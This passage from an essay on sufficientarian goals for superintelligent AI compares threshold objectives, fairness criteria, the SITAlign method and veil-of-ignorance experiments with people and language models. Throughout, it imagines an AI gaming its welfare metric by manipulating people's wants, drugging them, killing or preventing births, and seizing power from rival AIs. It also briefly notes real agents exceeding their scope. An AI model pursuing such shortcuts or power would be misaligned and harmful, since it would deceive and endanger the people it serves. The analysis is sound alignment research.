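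| Ranked objectives with a cut-off | Compare min(E(A), t), and compare E(B) if there is a tie | The same, with an answer when t is out of reach |
| Capped reward | Maximise E(min(A, t)) | Upper-limit sufficientarianism, judged ex post |

A constraint gives no guidance when no option satisfies it. With ranked objectives, the system still gets as close to t as it can. Ranked objectives also fix a fault in the two-step version of absolute priority, where the AI almost never reaches the second step. Suppose A is the share of people who have enough and t is 99 per cent. All plans with an expected share above 99 per cent count as tied, so the AI can turn to other goals. But 1 per cent of eight billion people is 80 million, and under this rule the same 80 million could go without enough every year.

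The effect of a capped reward depends largely on the period the cap covers. If the AI earns up to a fixed amount each day for keeping people at θ, it has a reason to act every day. If the cap applies to its total reward over all time, then once the AI reaches the cap it has no reason to care whether anyone has enough. People's needs recur, so an AI that could complete its welfare goal for good would eventually abandon them. The hope that the AI will provide enough and then stop therefore has to be a hope that it will stop expanding but keep looking after people.

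### The sufficientarian criterion in algorithmic fairness

Researchers on algorithmic fairness, who study automated decisions about matters such as loans, jobs and medical treatment, have used a constraint of the first kind. Most of the field's tests require some form of equality between social groups. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) sets out a sufficientarian alternative, which requires every group's expected utility to be at least t:

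E(U | J = j, A = a) ≥ t for every group a

U is the value of a decision to the person it affects, and A is now the group she belongs to. J picks out people with an equal moral claim, such as loan applicants who would repay.

The same paper uses a medical example to show why equality can be the wrong test. A new drug cures a cancer but gives some patients serious side effects. Measured in healthy years, a cured patient without side effects scores 0, an untreated patient −0.4 and a patient with side effects −0.8. The drug is therefore worth taking only if the chance of avoiding side effects is at least 50 per cent. Patients from a minority group are less likely to avoid them, so a hospital that treats everyone above 50 per cent treats a smaller share of that group. To equalise treatment rates, it would have to give the drug to minority patients whom it will probably harm, or withhold it from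 majority patients whom it would probably help. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, also identifies cases in which constraints meant to make a system fairer leave some groups much worse off.

The sufficientarian criterion doesn't require this. With t at −0.4, the hospital already meets the criterion, because neither group does worse on average than it would without treatment. With t at −0.2, the hospital would be unable to meet it if every minority patient's chance were below 50 per cent, because the best it could do for them would be −0.4.

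Group averages can also hide people who fall short. If five members of a group are at 250 and ninety-five are at 2, the average is 14.4, and the group passes a threshold of 10. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* avoids this by counting people. It measures first how many individuals are above the threshold, and then whether that share is the same in every group. The comparison between groups reveals a problem when 95 per cent of a population has enough but the rest all belong to one group. The overall count is still needed because the groups would also be equal if only 1 per cent of each had enough. But counting people, like the headcount view, ignores how far they fall short.

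A bank or hospital can meet any of these criteria in full, after which it need do nothing more on that criterion. But its system keeps maximising profit or whatever else the institution wants. The threshold limits only one part of the system's objective, and the rest remains open-ended.

### Satisficing in a language model

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) tests thresholds on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Its method, SITAlign, maximises one quality of an answer, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above set levels. It works as the model writes and needs no retraining. At each step, it takes ten candidates for the next word or part of a word and estimates, from sampled continuations, how the finished answer would score on each quality. It then shifts the odds between the candidates by an amount that depends on a multiplier for each threshold.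 The multiplier is zero if the expected score is comfortably above the threshold and positive if the threshold limits the system's choice. It resembles the weight w in the weighted objective, but is recalculated at every step.

The researchers first checked whether a threshold made sense. They scored answers for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0 and had another model, GPT-4, judge them. GPT-4 rated roughly 90 per cent of the answers scoring −12 or above as harmless, so there seemed to be little point in pushing the score much higher.

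In the main test, the researchers set the harmlessness threshold at a level where GPT-4 rated the answers at least as good as an ordinary model's half the time. SITAlign's answers then beat those of the leading rival method, which maximises a weighted mixture of both qualities, by 22.3 per cent on helpfulness, measured by how often GPT-4 judged an answer at least as good as the ordinary model's. In a second test, with helpfulness as the main objective and a threshold for humour, the margin was about 10 per cent. The rival did better on harmlessness and humour, as one would expect, since it had no threshold at which to stop improving them. When the researchers raised the thresholds, helpfulness fell, and the gains in the other quality soon levelled off.

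So settling for enough of one thing can leave room for more of another. The evidence comes from small models judged by a larger one, and about one in ten answers above the harmlessness threshold may still have been harmful. SITAlign also still maximises helpfulness, so it is closer to absolute priority followed by maximising than to satisficing. The most important question for a superintelligence is whether thresholds stop a system from exploiting flaws in its own score, and *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves that for future research.

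### Restraint as a design aim

Someone can favour restraint without accepting sufficientarianism as a theory of justice. Restraint here means building AIs with no goal, final or intermediate, that leads them to keep seeking more as the available resources grow. Such an AI gains little from taking over the world, so several could exist alongside people with different values, and those values could keep changing. An unrestrained AI with slightly wrong values would apply the error everywhere, and even one with the values its designers intended would impose them on everyone else.

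A related idea is to aim for any future that people could accept, instead of the best one. There are many more acceptable futures than ideal ones, so the target should be easier to hit. Sufficientarianism offers a natural way to define the acceptable futures, as those in which everyone has enough.

An AI that maximises its chance of meeting a goal will choose the most secure outcome that counts as success, even if many others would also count. That outcome might be a world in which people live in sealed and monitored homes. If the designer's definition of "enough" mistakenly allows a bad outcome, nothing keeps the AI from choosing it. Scoring plans as pass or fail, with a separate rule that favours the least control, would reduce this danger. The designer would still have to say what is acceptable, and people would disagree about that too. Some might accept an AI that disabled every powerful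 computer on Earth but otherwise left people alone.

Limits on single tasks can also fail when the tasks combine. Writing a detailed plan to maximise a company's profit is a task that can be finished, and so is carrying out an existing plan. Two restrained AIs, one for each task, could together maximise the company's profit, which neither was supposed to do. In 2026, AI agents with bounded tasks also acted outside their permitted scope on several occasions. These incidents are very weak evidence about welfare goals, because the tasks did not concern welfare and a limited assignment is different from a utility function that levels off.

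Competition may be the hardest problem. Companies and governments might prefer AIs that always try to do more, and a restrained AI could lose influence to them. An AI whose goal is to keep everyone above the threshold θ would have a reason to stop such rivals from appearing, since an unrestrained AI might push billions of people below it. To prevent them reliably, the restrained AI might have to take most of the power that its restraint was supposed to leave with people.

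## Enough of what, and for whom

So far the threshold θ has been a level on an unspecified scale, and the people who must reach it have been a fixed group. A designer has to specify both the scale and the group, because an AI acts on what it measures. If people can cross θ on the chosen scale without their lives improving, an AI looking for the surest or easiest way to meet its goal may well choose that route. The shortcuts described below follow from the metrics, but the philosophers who favour those metrics don't propose them.

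### Money

Frankfurt's original argument concerned money, which is the easiest metric to check. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* notes that an outsider can in principle observe and verify how much money people have, but their welfare is private information that they have to reveal. An AI also can't meet a money threshold by changing anyone's mind.

A superintelligent AI can change what money buys. If the sufficiency threshold θ is an income of $30,000 a year, the AI could credit everyone with that amount and let prices rise tenfold. Tying θ to a price index helps only if the index covers the right goods. Otherwise the AI could make the indexed goods cheap and let everything else become unobtainable.

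Even an honest AI would treat some people badly if it measured "enough" in money, because the same sum does more for one person than for another. If two people each have $30,000 and one has to spend $12,000 of it on a wheelchair and a carer, she has only $18,000 left for everything else. In *Capabilitarian Sufficiency*, Axelsen and Nielsen repeat Amartya Sen's criticism that resource metrics overlook differences in people's ability to turn resources into things they can do and be. A designer could set a separate money threshold for each person, but would need another metric to work out how much each person required.

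### Contentment

Frankfurt's own test was whether a person is, or could reasonably be, content with having no more. Write mᵢ for what person i has and cᵢ for the amount that would content her. An AI that minimised the shortfall would then minimise:

the sum of cᵢ − mᵢ over every person i with mᵢ < cᵢ

The AI can change both what a person has and what she wants. If she has 6 units and wants 10, it can give her four more or persuade her to want only 6. Either would bring her shortfall to zero, and persuasion might take almost no effort for an AI that talks with billions of people every day. Once everyone was content, the AI would also have a reason to stop their wants from growing, for example by discouraging them from travelling, studying or meeting anyone who lived better.

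A designer could measure cᵢ before the AI starts work and ignore later changes. Lowering people's wants would then not help the AI reach its goal. But people change their aims for good reasons. Someone who wanted little at 20 may want to train as a surgeon at 35, and the AI would hold her to her earlier wants. Counting only the changes that the AI didn't cause would be better in principle, but an AI that advises people all day influences nearly every change.

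Wanting less is sometimes good for people. By Frankfurt's standards, an AI that cured someone of envying her neighbours might benefit her, while one that talked her out of medical school would not. The formula can't distinguish these cases if cᵢ falls by the same amount in both.

On Frankfurt's test, a person has enough if she is content or if it would be reasonable for her to be content. A designer could keep only the second condition, so that sedating her would not count as giving her enough. But the AI could still reduce what she needs by changing her aims, because on Frankfurt's account her needs depend on what she cares about and is trying to do. For example, if the AI got her to give up surgery for gardening, she could reasonably be content with a garden.

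This version also requires the AI to judge when contentment is reasonable, and the AI's score would rise each time it decided that another person ought to be satisfied. The designer could give that decision to human juries instead, but juries could examine only a small sample of lives, and the AI might know how to persuade them.

### Welfare and adaptive preferences

Crisp sets his threshold in welfare, meaning how good a life is for the individual who lives it. He mentions three accounts of what welfare is, and each gives an AI a different shortcut:

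- On hedonism, welfare is the balance of enjoyable over painful mental states. The AI could meet the threshold with a drug.
- On desire accounts, welfare depends on people getting what they want. The AI could change what they want, as it could with contentment.
- On objective-list accounts, welfare consists in having certain goods, such as knowledge and friendship. The AI could supply artificial companions and count them as friends.

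People also lower their expectations without any AI. Corvino (2019), in *Utility, Priorities, and Quiescent Sufficiency*, discusses adaptive preferences, which form when people are deprived for so long that they get used to it and expect much less. A poor person may then be happier than a rich one.

Corvino's figures can illustrate how this misdirects help. Someone has €2,000 to give to either Giulio, who is well off, or Marco, who is relatively poor. Giulio would gain 20 units of utility and Marco 17. A prioritarian might weight Giulio's gain by 5 and Marco's by 7, because Marco's welfare is lower. Giulio then scores 100 and Marco 119, so Marco gets the money. But if Marco has adapted to his poverty and is happier than Giulio, the weights swap. Giulio then scores 140 and Marco 85, so Giulio gets the money even though he is richer.

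The result is worse with a threshold and absolute priority. If θ is 10, a destitute woman who has adapted to her circumstances may be at 12 and a disappointed millionaire at 8. The AI has to help the millionaire first, however much the woman could gain. It also has a reason to keep her from learning how other people live, since that might bring her below 10. Corvino's remedy for prioritarians is to measure either social income or capabilities.

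### Capabilities

Capabilities are real opportunities, and Martha Nussbaum lists ten central ones: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She holds that people need all ten to live with human dignity.

An AI can no longer meet this metric directly by lowering people's wants. If there is no school, a girl lacks the opportunity to go to one whether or not she wants it. But the metric counts opportunities, and Axelsen and Nielsen accept that a person who turns one down still has enough. An AI could make a university place available to every adult and persuade nearly all of them not to apply, so that everyone had the opportunity but very few got the education.

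*Capabilitarian Sufficiency* contains a partial answer. It sorts central capabilities into those concerning people's biological and physical needs, their interests as agents, and their interests as social beings. The capabilities tied to agency include critical thinking and understanding what a choice means for one's life. An AI that kept people out of university by dulling their judgement would push them below the threshold for those capabilities. Axelsen and Nielsen also deny that more of one central capability can make up for a lack of another, so better health care wouldn't compensate for the loss.

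A strong reason to prefer capabilities as the metric for an AI is that, under this metric, manipulating people can count as leaving them with too little. But somebody has to decide where honest persuasion ends and manipulation begins, and an AI with a sufficientarian goal would benefit from counting more of its influence as honest persuasion. The designer would need people outside the AI's influence to check where the line is drawn.

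Capabilities are also hard to add up. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* assigns each person a combination of levels. If hers isn't enough, her gap is the number of steps to the nearest combination that is only just enough. Suppose enough means at least level 3 in both health and education. Someone at health 1 and education 3 is two steps away, and so is someone at level 2 in both. One step in health therefore counts the same as one in education, which brings back the trade-offs that Axelsen and Nielsen reject.

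A more serious fault is that the measure also counts steps above the required level when a person falls short in something else. Someone at health 1 and education 5 is therefore four steps from the threshold, and an AI could halve that distance by taking away two levels of her education. A designer should count only the steps by which a person falls short.

### Who sets the threshold

Nussbaum defends one list of capabilities for all cultures. Sen declines to give a list, partly because he thinks people should have a say in which capabilities matter. He also warns that a "fixed forever" list would deny the possibility of progress in social understanding. Corvino likewise expects thresholds to change. On his view, a threshold goes dormant once everyone has crossed it and becomes active again if anyone falls below it, and new needs may require new thresholds.

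An AI still needs a definite threshold at any given time. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings*, by Marcello Basili, Ernesto Savaglio and Stefano Vannucci, observes that philosophers of sufficiency seldom explain how to choose one, and proposes a vote. Each voter submits a threshold system, a set of alternative combinations of capabilities. A person has enough if she reaches at least one of them. Under simple majority rule, a combination counts as enough if it is enough under more than half of the voters' systems.

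On a single scale, this rule selects the middle proposal. Suppose five voters propose thresholds of 6, 8, 10, 14 and 30. The result is 10. The voter who wants 30 gains nothing by writing 112, because the middle proposal is still 10. If the AI took the average instead, honest votes would give 13.6, and she could raise the result to 30 by writing 112. The voter who wants 8 can't lower the middle proposal by writing 0, and writing more than 10 would only raise it.

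Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci prove that simple majority rule has the same property for threshold systems over many capabilities. No voter can get a result she prefers by misreporting her opinion. The rule also treats all voters alike and adopts any proposal that everyone makes. The proof needs several assumptions:

- Each capability has a finite number of levels, which outsiders can observe and verify. This excludes welfare and contentment.
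- The same thresholds apply to everyone, and whether one person has enough never depends on what others have. Political influence fits this condition only if its scale already records a person's standing relative to others.
- The number of voters is odd. If it is even, the voters can choose a president by lot and give her a second vote.
- Preferences are single-peaked. Each voter likes her own proposal best, and never prefers a result further away to one that lies between it and her own.

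The last assumption may fail if people vote in their own interest. Consider a woman at level 12 who expects the AI to give absolute priority to people below the threshold. Her first choice might be a threshold of 13, because it would give her priority. Her second choice might be 2, because helping people up to that level would require little from her. She might rank 12 last, although it lies between 2 and 13, because it would require a lot from her and give her no priority. Voters who judge what people in general need are more likely to meet the assumption.

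The rule also doesn't stop an AI from changing what voters honestly believe. The AI would only have to persuade the voter in the middle. If it convinced the person who proposed 10 that 8 was enough, the result would fall to 8. The vote also represents only those who take part, which excludes animals and everyone not yet born.

### Fewer people, fewer shortfalls

An AI that counts only living people can meet some sufficientarian goals by killing people below the threshold, because someone who doesn't exist isn't below it. Other formulas lead to the same choices when the population is fixed, but reward the AI for creating people in misery.

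The table scores three changes to the four people at (2, 9, 12, 40), with θ at 10. The weighted objective uses w = 14.

| Goal | Starting score | Kill the two below 10 | Raise both to 10 | Add 100 people at level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise headcount | 2 | 0 | 0 | 102 |
| Minimise shortfall | 9 | 0 | 0 | 909 |
| Maximise the sum of min(uᵢ, 10) | 31 | 20 | 40 | 131 |
| Maximise the weighted sum | 466 | 312 | 592 | 1,866 |

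An AI with either of the first two goals is indifferent between helping the two people and killing them, so it would kill them if that were easier. An AI with either of the last two would rather add a hundred destitute people than help anyone who already exists. Minimising a linear shortfall and maximising the capped sum are the same goal when the population is fixed, but a designer who switched from one to the other for convenience would completely change the AI's policy on births and deaths.

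Measuring well-being over whole lives removes much of the reason to kill. Bossert and colleagues define a person's level as lifetime well-being, and a designer can count everyone who ever lives, so that people remain in the sum after they die. Suppose the threshold is 10. If a woman's life would have reached level 6 and killing her leaves it at 4, her shortfall rises from 4 to 6. But if the rest of her life would be bad, the AI has a reason to end it, whatever she wants. And if her life is already at 30, killing her still leaves her with enough, so an AI that gives absolute priority to people below the threshold would do it to slightly reduce someone else's shortfall. The designer would need a separate rule against killing.

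Such a rule allows an AI to prevent births. Suppose the threshold is 10 and 100 children would be born, 99 with lives at level 40 and one with a life at 9. Their births would add one unit of shortfall and 2,970 units above the threshold. An AI that gave absolute priority to avoiding shortfall would prevent all 100 births. If it judged shortfall ex post, even a very small chance that one child would fall below the threshold would be enough reason to prevent them. The AI would therefore try to prevent all future births, unless childlessness pushed existing people below the threshold.

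Measuring sufficiency by capabilities gives the AI some reason not to prevent births, because Axelsen and Nielsen include reproduction among the capabilities people need. Stopping people from having children would leave them below the threshold. But the AI might still accept that shortfall in one generation to avoid shortfalls among all of that generation's descendants. Or it could persuade people not to have children, which would leave their opportunity to reproduce intact.

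Huseby's article on population ethics considers a theory in which shortfalls from a sufficient level of welfare are bad and nothing else about welfare matters, according to its abstract on PhilArchive. If this were an AI's whole goal, an empty world would satisfy it as well as one full of people with wonderful lives. Huseby limits the claim to welfare, so someone who accepts it can still appeal to other values to oppose extinction.

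### Critical levels

*Critical‐level Sufficientarianism* (Kamaga, Cato and Bossert, 2021) builds on the idea of a critical level from population ethics, which is the lifetime well-being at which adding a person, without affecting anyone else, makes the world neither better nor worse. The paper sets the critical level at θ. The two-step formula for absolute priority given earlier already works this way, because it measures everyone's well-being from θ. An extra person below θ increases the shortfall, and an extra person above θ adds to the total in the second step.

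An empty world is therefore worse than one in which everyone has more than enough. But the AI would still prevent the 100 births, because it hardly ever reaches the second step.

This version also faces two standard problems in population ethics. Both refer to a neutral life, which is as good for the person living it as a life without any experiences. Bossert and colleagues assign such a life a value of 0.

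A theory implies the repugnant conclusion if, however good the lives in one population are, it ranks some larger population with lives barely above 0 as better. It implies the sadistic conclusion if it can rank adding people with lives below 0 as better than adding people with lives above 0. Suppose the threshold θ is 10 and the shortfall is linear. Adding one person at −5 creates a shortfall of 15, and adding twenty people at 9 creates a total shortfall of 20. If the AI had to choose between them, it would add the person at −5, whose life is worse than nothing.

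Bossert and colleagues try to avoid both conclusions by separating the critical level from the threshold, θ. They first show that the critical level can't be lower than θ. Suppose θ is 10 and the critical level is 8. Absolute priority ranks (9, 10) above (8, 1000, 1000), because 9 is better than 8 and the others already have enough. But adding a person at the critical level makes an outcome neither better nor worse, so (8, 1000, 1000) is exactly as good as (1000, 1000). It follows that having two people at 9 and 10 is better than having the same two people at 1,000 each, which is absurd.

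They then prove that their principle avoids both conclusions only if θ is 0 and the critical level is above 0. The 2021 version can't meet this condition because its two levels have to be equal. If both are 0, it implies the repugnant conclusion, and if both are above 0, it implies the sadistic conclusion.

Setting θ at 0 solves the problem, but it means a person has enough as soon as her life is no worse than having no experiences at all. Frankfurt, Crisp, and Axelsen and Nielsen all mean far more than that by "enough". Setting θ at 0 also wouldn't make an AI safe. Any child might turn out to have a life below 0, so an AI that gave absolute priority to people below the threshold would still have to prevent the birth.

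Combining a critical level with finite weights works better. Suppose an AI with the weighted objective scores each life by how far its value is above or below the value of a life at θ. With w at 14, a new person at level 1 scores −126, so the AI has no reason to create people in misery. The 100 births score 2,970 minus 14, so it allows them. But it would also favour creating as many people above θ as it could. A designer who wanted people to decide for themselves whether to have children would have to exclude births from the AI's score or forbid the AI to influence them.

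### Future generations

Some births will happen whatever the AI does, but its choices will affect who is born. This is a problem for principles that judge an action by whether it made someone worse off. If an AI uses up resources and the resulting changes in people's lives lead to different children being born, those children would not have been better off otherwise, because they wouldn't have existed. A fixed threshold doesn't require this comparison, since a child below θ has too little regardless of who might have been born instead.

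Casal argues that a duty to leave enough for future people is badly underspecified without some account of how many there will be. If the population grows forever, nobody can leave enough. If it keeps shrinking, the duty permits widespread environmental destruction, as long as the few who remain can cope. Future people could have enough while living like astronauts, with pills for food and no birds. Extinction would also ensure that no future human being was deprived.

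She therefore proposes a duty to leave enough for enough others, so that a sufficiently large population can continue the valuable things humanity has begun. An AI's goal could include this as a minimum number of people above θ in every generation, so that emptying the world would count as failure. But the reason for the minimum is the value of what humanity does, not people having enough, so the goal is no longer purely sufficientarian. Casal also sees reasons against growth once the population is large enough, since every extra birth carries some risk of deprivation. She leaves open whether extinction would be better than a future in which everyone permanently lacked enough.

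Casal notes that there may be more than a billion future people for each person alive now, so principles that add up benefits could demand enormous sacrifices from the present. Sufficiency with absolute priority is no more moderate, even though future people's claims end once they have enough, because an AI could always set aside a little more of our surplus against some distant shortage. Casal points out that we can know we don't need something but can't be sure that future people won't need it. She uses this to argue for conserving nature, but it would also give an AI a reason to hoard.

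### Animals and digital minds

Crisp applies his principle to any being whose welfare is too low for a sufficiently good life, and he tests it with the example of a contented dog. The threshold is a welfare level of 5. A thousand people in considerable pain are at 6, and the dog is at 3 because even a happy dog's life contains less welfare than most human lives. We can either relieve the people's pain, which would raise each of them to 20, or give the dog better biscuits, which would raise it to 4. Because the people already have enough, absolute priority for those below the threshold requires us to help the dog.

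Crisp is prepared to take this result seriously. He says he can feel something like compassion, or perhaps pity, for a contented animal, because its abilities are so limited. He also considers an approach from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, which judges each being by how well it is doing for a creature with its capacities. By that standard a contented dog is not unfortunate, and the people would get their pain relief. But Crisp doubts this adjustment is necessary.

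If θ is the same for every being and most animals can never reach it, their claims would never be fully met. An AI that gave absolute priority to beings below the threshold would then spend everything people had above it on animals. It could also reduce the shortfall by stopping animals from breeding or altering their minds until they could reach θ. Nature would disappear in either case, which is the opposite of what Casal wants from sufficiency. She argues that animals need resources that humans merely desire. A threshold based on each animal's own needs would fit her view much better than Crisp's single scale.

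Crisp's principle would also cover any digital mind that had welfare. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that people might mistreat such minds without realising it, and an AI that left them out would do the same. But including them would give enormous influence to whoever could create them. If someone ran a billion copies of a mind at level 9, an AI that gave absolute priority to those below the threshold would have to attend to the copies before anyone above it. The threshold would also be unclear, because a mind that ran a thousand times as fast as a human brain could experience in about a month the eighty good years that Crisp thinks are enough.

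## Which principle people choose when they do not know their place

Philosophers have not settled which of these principles is right, so a designer might ask the people who would have to live under the AI. Their answers could be biased, because the rich have reason to want a low threshold and the poor a high one. To remove this bias, John Rawls proposed a thought experiment, the veil of ignorance, in which nobody can tailor a principle to suit themselves. As *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* describes it, people behind the veil choose principles for their society without knowing their own status, race, gender, wealth or abilities.

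Rawls argued that people behind the veil would make the worst-off person as well off as possible. The economist John Harsanyi, who had proposed a similar test in the 1950s, argued that they would maximise average utility. Both relied on reasoning alone, but Frohlich and Oppenheimer ran the experiment with real groups in *Choosing Justice* (1992). They expected neither answer, citing a theoretical result by Roger Howe and John Roemer which implies that moderately risk-averse people would guarantee a minimum income and otherwise leave incomes alone.

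### The experiments with student groups

Each group consisted of five students from the University of Manitoba in Canada, the University of Maryland or Florida State University in the United States, or Warsaw University in Poland. They didn't know which income they would receive, but they still knew who they were, so this veil was much thinner than Rawls's. They began by reading about four principles, illustrated with these yearly incomes:

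| Distribution | High | Medium high | Medium | Medium low | Low | Principle that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,000 | $27,000 | $24,000 | $13,000 | $12,000 | Maximise the average |
| 2 | $28,000 | $22,000 | $20,000 | $17,000 | $13,000 | Maximise the average, with a gap of at most $15,000 between highest and lowest |
| 3 | $31,000 | $24,000 | $21,000 | $16,000 | $14,000 | Maximise the average, with a minimum of $14,000 |
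| 4 | $21,000 | $20,000 | $19,000 | $16,000 | $15,000 | Maximise the lowest income |

Distribution 4 gives the lowest class $1,000 more than distribution 3 does, but it costs the three highest classes between $2,000 and $10,000 each.

In the standard version, each student passed a short test and then made four choices of this kind on her own. After each choice she drew an income class from a bag and earned a dollar for every $10,000 of income. The group then discussed the principles, for about 25 minutes on average, and tried to agree on one by secret ballot. Members could propose principles of their own. They knew the stakes were higher this time, but not which distributions were available. If they agreed, the experimenters used a distribution that fitted their principle and assigned each member an income from it at random. If they did not agree, the experimenters picked one at random from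 all the distributions.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer report the choices of 88 groups:

| Group's choice | Groups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the average above a guaranteed minimum | 63 | 72% |
| Maximise the average | 10 | 11% |
| Maximise the average within a limited gap | 7 | 8% |
| Maximise the lowest income | 1 | 1% |
| No agreement | 7 | 8% |

Five of these groups did not need unanimity to decide. The seven groups that failed to agree were all in Poland, where the experimenters ended the session at the first impasse. Groups elsewhere could keep talking, and all of them reached a decision.

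The guaranteed minimum stayed popular when Frohlich and Oppenheimer changed the conditions. In some sessions they made the worst incomes lower, and in others they gave students a $40 credit and had them choose how to share out losses from it. No group in these sessions chose Rawls's principle, though either change might have pushed students towards it. When the experimenters removed every mention of justice from the booklet, four of six groups still chose a guaranteed minimum. So did 15 of the 18 groups whose members had to earn their incomes by correcting spelling mistakes, a task they had not seen when they chose.

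The transcripts suggest why. Students wanted nobody to starve, but they worried that generous support would discourage work. One said of the poor that "with a floor they just don't get that incentive". Many also disliked any limit on what they themselves might earn.

The groups agreed much less about how high the minimum should be. Across 61 groups, it ranged from $2,000 to $24,000 a year. The averages at the three North American universities were between $10,269 and $11,272, slightly above a hypothetical poverty line of $10,000, while the Polish average was $19,733. Two Maryland groups tied the minimum to average income instead of naming a sum.

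Other experiments have had less uniform results. Some have found support for similar mixed principles, but the veil more often leads people to give greater priority to the worst off, according to the review of earlier work in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023). *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) cites studies in which a model of inequality aversion explains people's choices better than the utilitarian sum does. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) replaces income with life satisfaction, a metric closer to welfare, and had participants choose between societies with different averages and spreads of it without knowing where they would fall. But a dislike of inequality doesn't show that people prefer a threshold, because a prioritarian or an egalitarian could make the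 same choices.

### A principle for an AI assistant

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel proposed using the veil of ignorance to choose principles for AI. He expected people behind it to favour egalitarian or prioritarian principles. On a strong version of these principles, an AI would have to benefit the world's worst-off people to count as aligned with human values.

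Weidinger and colleagues, who include Gabriel, tested the idea in five online studies. They recruited 2,508 people, all UK residents in the first four studies at least, and analysed the answers of 2,101 after excluding those who failed comprehension questions. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, helped by an AI assistant. Some fields had many more trees than others. The participant chose what the assistant should do, either before or after learning which field was hers. (The other three players were computer programs, though in most of the studies she believed they were people.)

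The participant had only two options, neither of which was a threshold rule. The assistant could collect trees for the most disadvantaged players, or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players who already had good fields. The researchers call the first option prioritarian, but it is closer to maximin because it helps the worst off without weighing how much others could gain.

Most participants behind the veil chose to help the worst off. In the first study, with 239 recruits, the odds of choosing that option were about nine times as high behind the veil as among people who knew their field, though the estimate was imprecise (2.7 to 37.6 times). In the two largest studies, with about 890 recruits each, the odds were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high. The effect persisted in a fourth study, where participants knew that the other players were bots. It was not statistically significant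 in the fifth, which replaced the descriptions of the two options with "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only charts of their results. The words "most disadvantaged" may therefore explain part of the effect.

The researchers then gave each participant a new field and asked them to choose again for a hypothetical round. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst off now stood to lose by it. Among them, 66 per cent of those who had first chosen behind the veil made the same choice again, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their field. Of the people who had chosen the largest harvest behind the veil and no longer benefited from it, only 29 per cent chose it again.

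These results are compatible with Frohlich and Oppenheimer's. If people who want a guaranteed minimum can only choose between helping the worst off and maximising the total, they may well help the worst off, who are most likely to be below the minimum. When Frohlich and Oppenheimer let students choose a guaranteed minimum, almost none supported maximin. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing mixed principles of this kind for AI. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test with human participants.

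### Language models in the same experiment

In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, however, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) gave the students' task to groups of language models playing university students. The models took turns to speak, remembered earlier rounds and voted on the same four principles. The researchers compared these groups with the 34 human groups from the standard version of the experiment, then varied the models and the language of the instructions assigning each model its role.

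| Groups | Average above a minimum | Lowest income | Average | Limited gap | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human students | 23 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Language models, main test | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Chinese models | 15 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| US models | 21 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Instructions in English | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Instructions in Mandarin | 27 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Instructions in Spanish | 17 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 15 |

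Deck and colleagues conclude that groups of models agree more readily than groups of people. Their comparison exaggerates the difference, because all seven human groups that failed to agree were in the Polish sessions that ended early. Among the groups that did agree, 23 of 27 human groups and 29 of 30 model groups chose the guaranteed minimum, which is a smaller difference.

The variation between models matters more to a designer. Nearly half the groups of Chinese models that reached agreement chose to maximise the lowest income, a rule with no threshold. If a designer let an AI work out a principle by imagining itself behind a veil of ignorance, the principle it chose might depend on which company trained it or which language it was using.

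It is also unclear what we can infer from a language model's choice. The payoffs were symbolic, and a model has no place in society for the experiment to conceal. Its training text probably includes discussions of Rawls, and perhaps of the original experiment, so it may be repeating a result from that text.

Other tests suggest that models don't reliably share people's views about distribution. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) found that models' allocations did not match human preferences and that the models failed to use money to reduce inequality. Some models behaved very differently when they could pick an allocation from a menu instead of devising one. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) notes that such studies usually cast the model as an outside planner. It instead gives the model a share of its own in the same problems that people face.

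### The variant the groups chose

The students' favourite rule resembles absolute priority followed by maximising. Frohlich and Oppenheimer also had an instruction for groups that asked for more than any distribution could provide. The experimenters would then use the distribution with the highest achievable minimum. With L for the lowest income and θ for the guaranteed minimum, an AI following the complete rule would:

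1. maximise min(L, θ);
2. among options that tie, maximise the average.

This differs from Crisp's principle because the first step depends only on the lowest level, not on everyone's shortfall. In the four-person example, with θ at 10, the AI chooses B, which raises the lowest level from 2 to 8. If B were unavailable, A and C would tie at the first step, and the AI would choose C for its higher average. An AI that minimised shortfall would instead choose A, which brings the person at 9 up to the threshold. If people had set θ at 2, the AI would choose C even with B available.

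The rule the students chose fits absolute priority better than their reasons for choosing it do. They could have asked for the highest achievable minimum but hardly ever did, because they thought it would reduce incentives and income too much. They set the level of the minimum by weighing gains to the poor against losses to everyone else, much as the weighted objective does. The experiment also dealt only with income, so it left out the incurable illnesses that make absolute priority so demanding.

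The students' choices give the negative thesis some support, since only seven groups wanted to limit the gap between the richest and the poorest. But the gaps they considered were modest. In the standard practice rounds, the largest income was $100,000, less than eight times the lowest income in the same distribution. Students who accepted a gap of that size might still object to an AI that left three people at 10 and raised the fourth to 1,000.

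### How far the evidence reaches

In the practice rounds, a $24,000 income paid participants $1.20 more than a $12,000 one. Frohlich and Oppenheimer admit that this falls far short of the stakes in Rawls's question, which concerns a whole life and the lives of one's children. Raising the stakes to $40 didn't change the results much, but that is still far less than what Rawls had in mind. People might care far more about the worst outcome if it were permanent.

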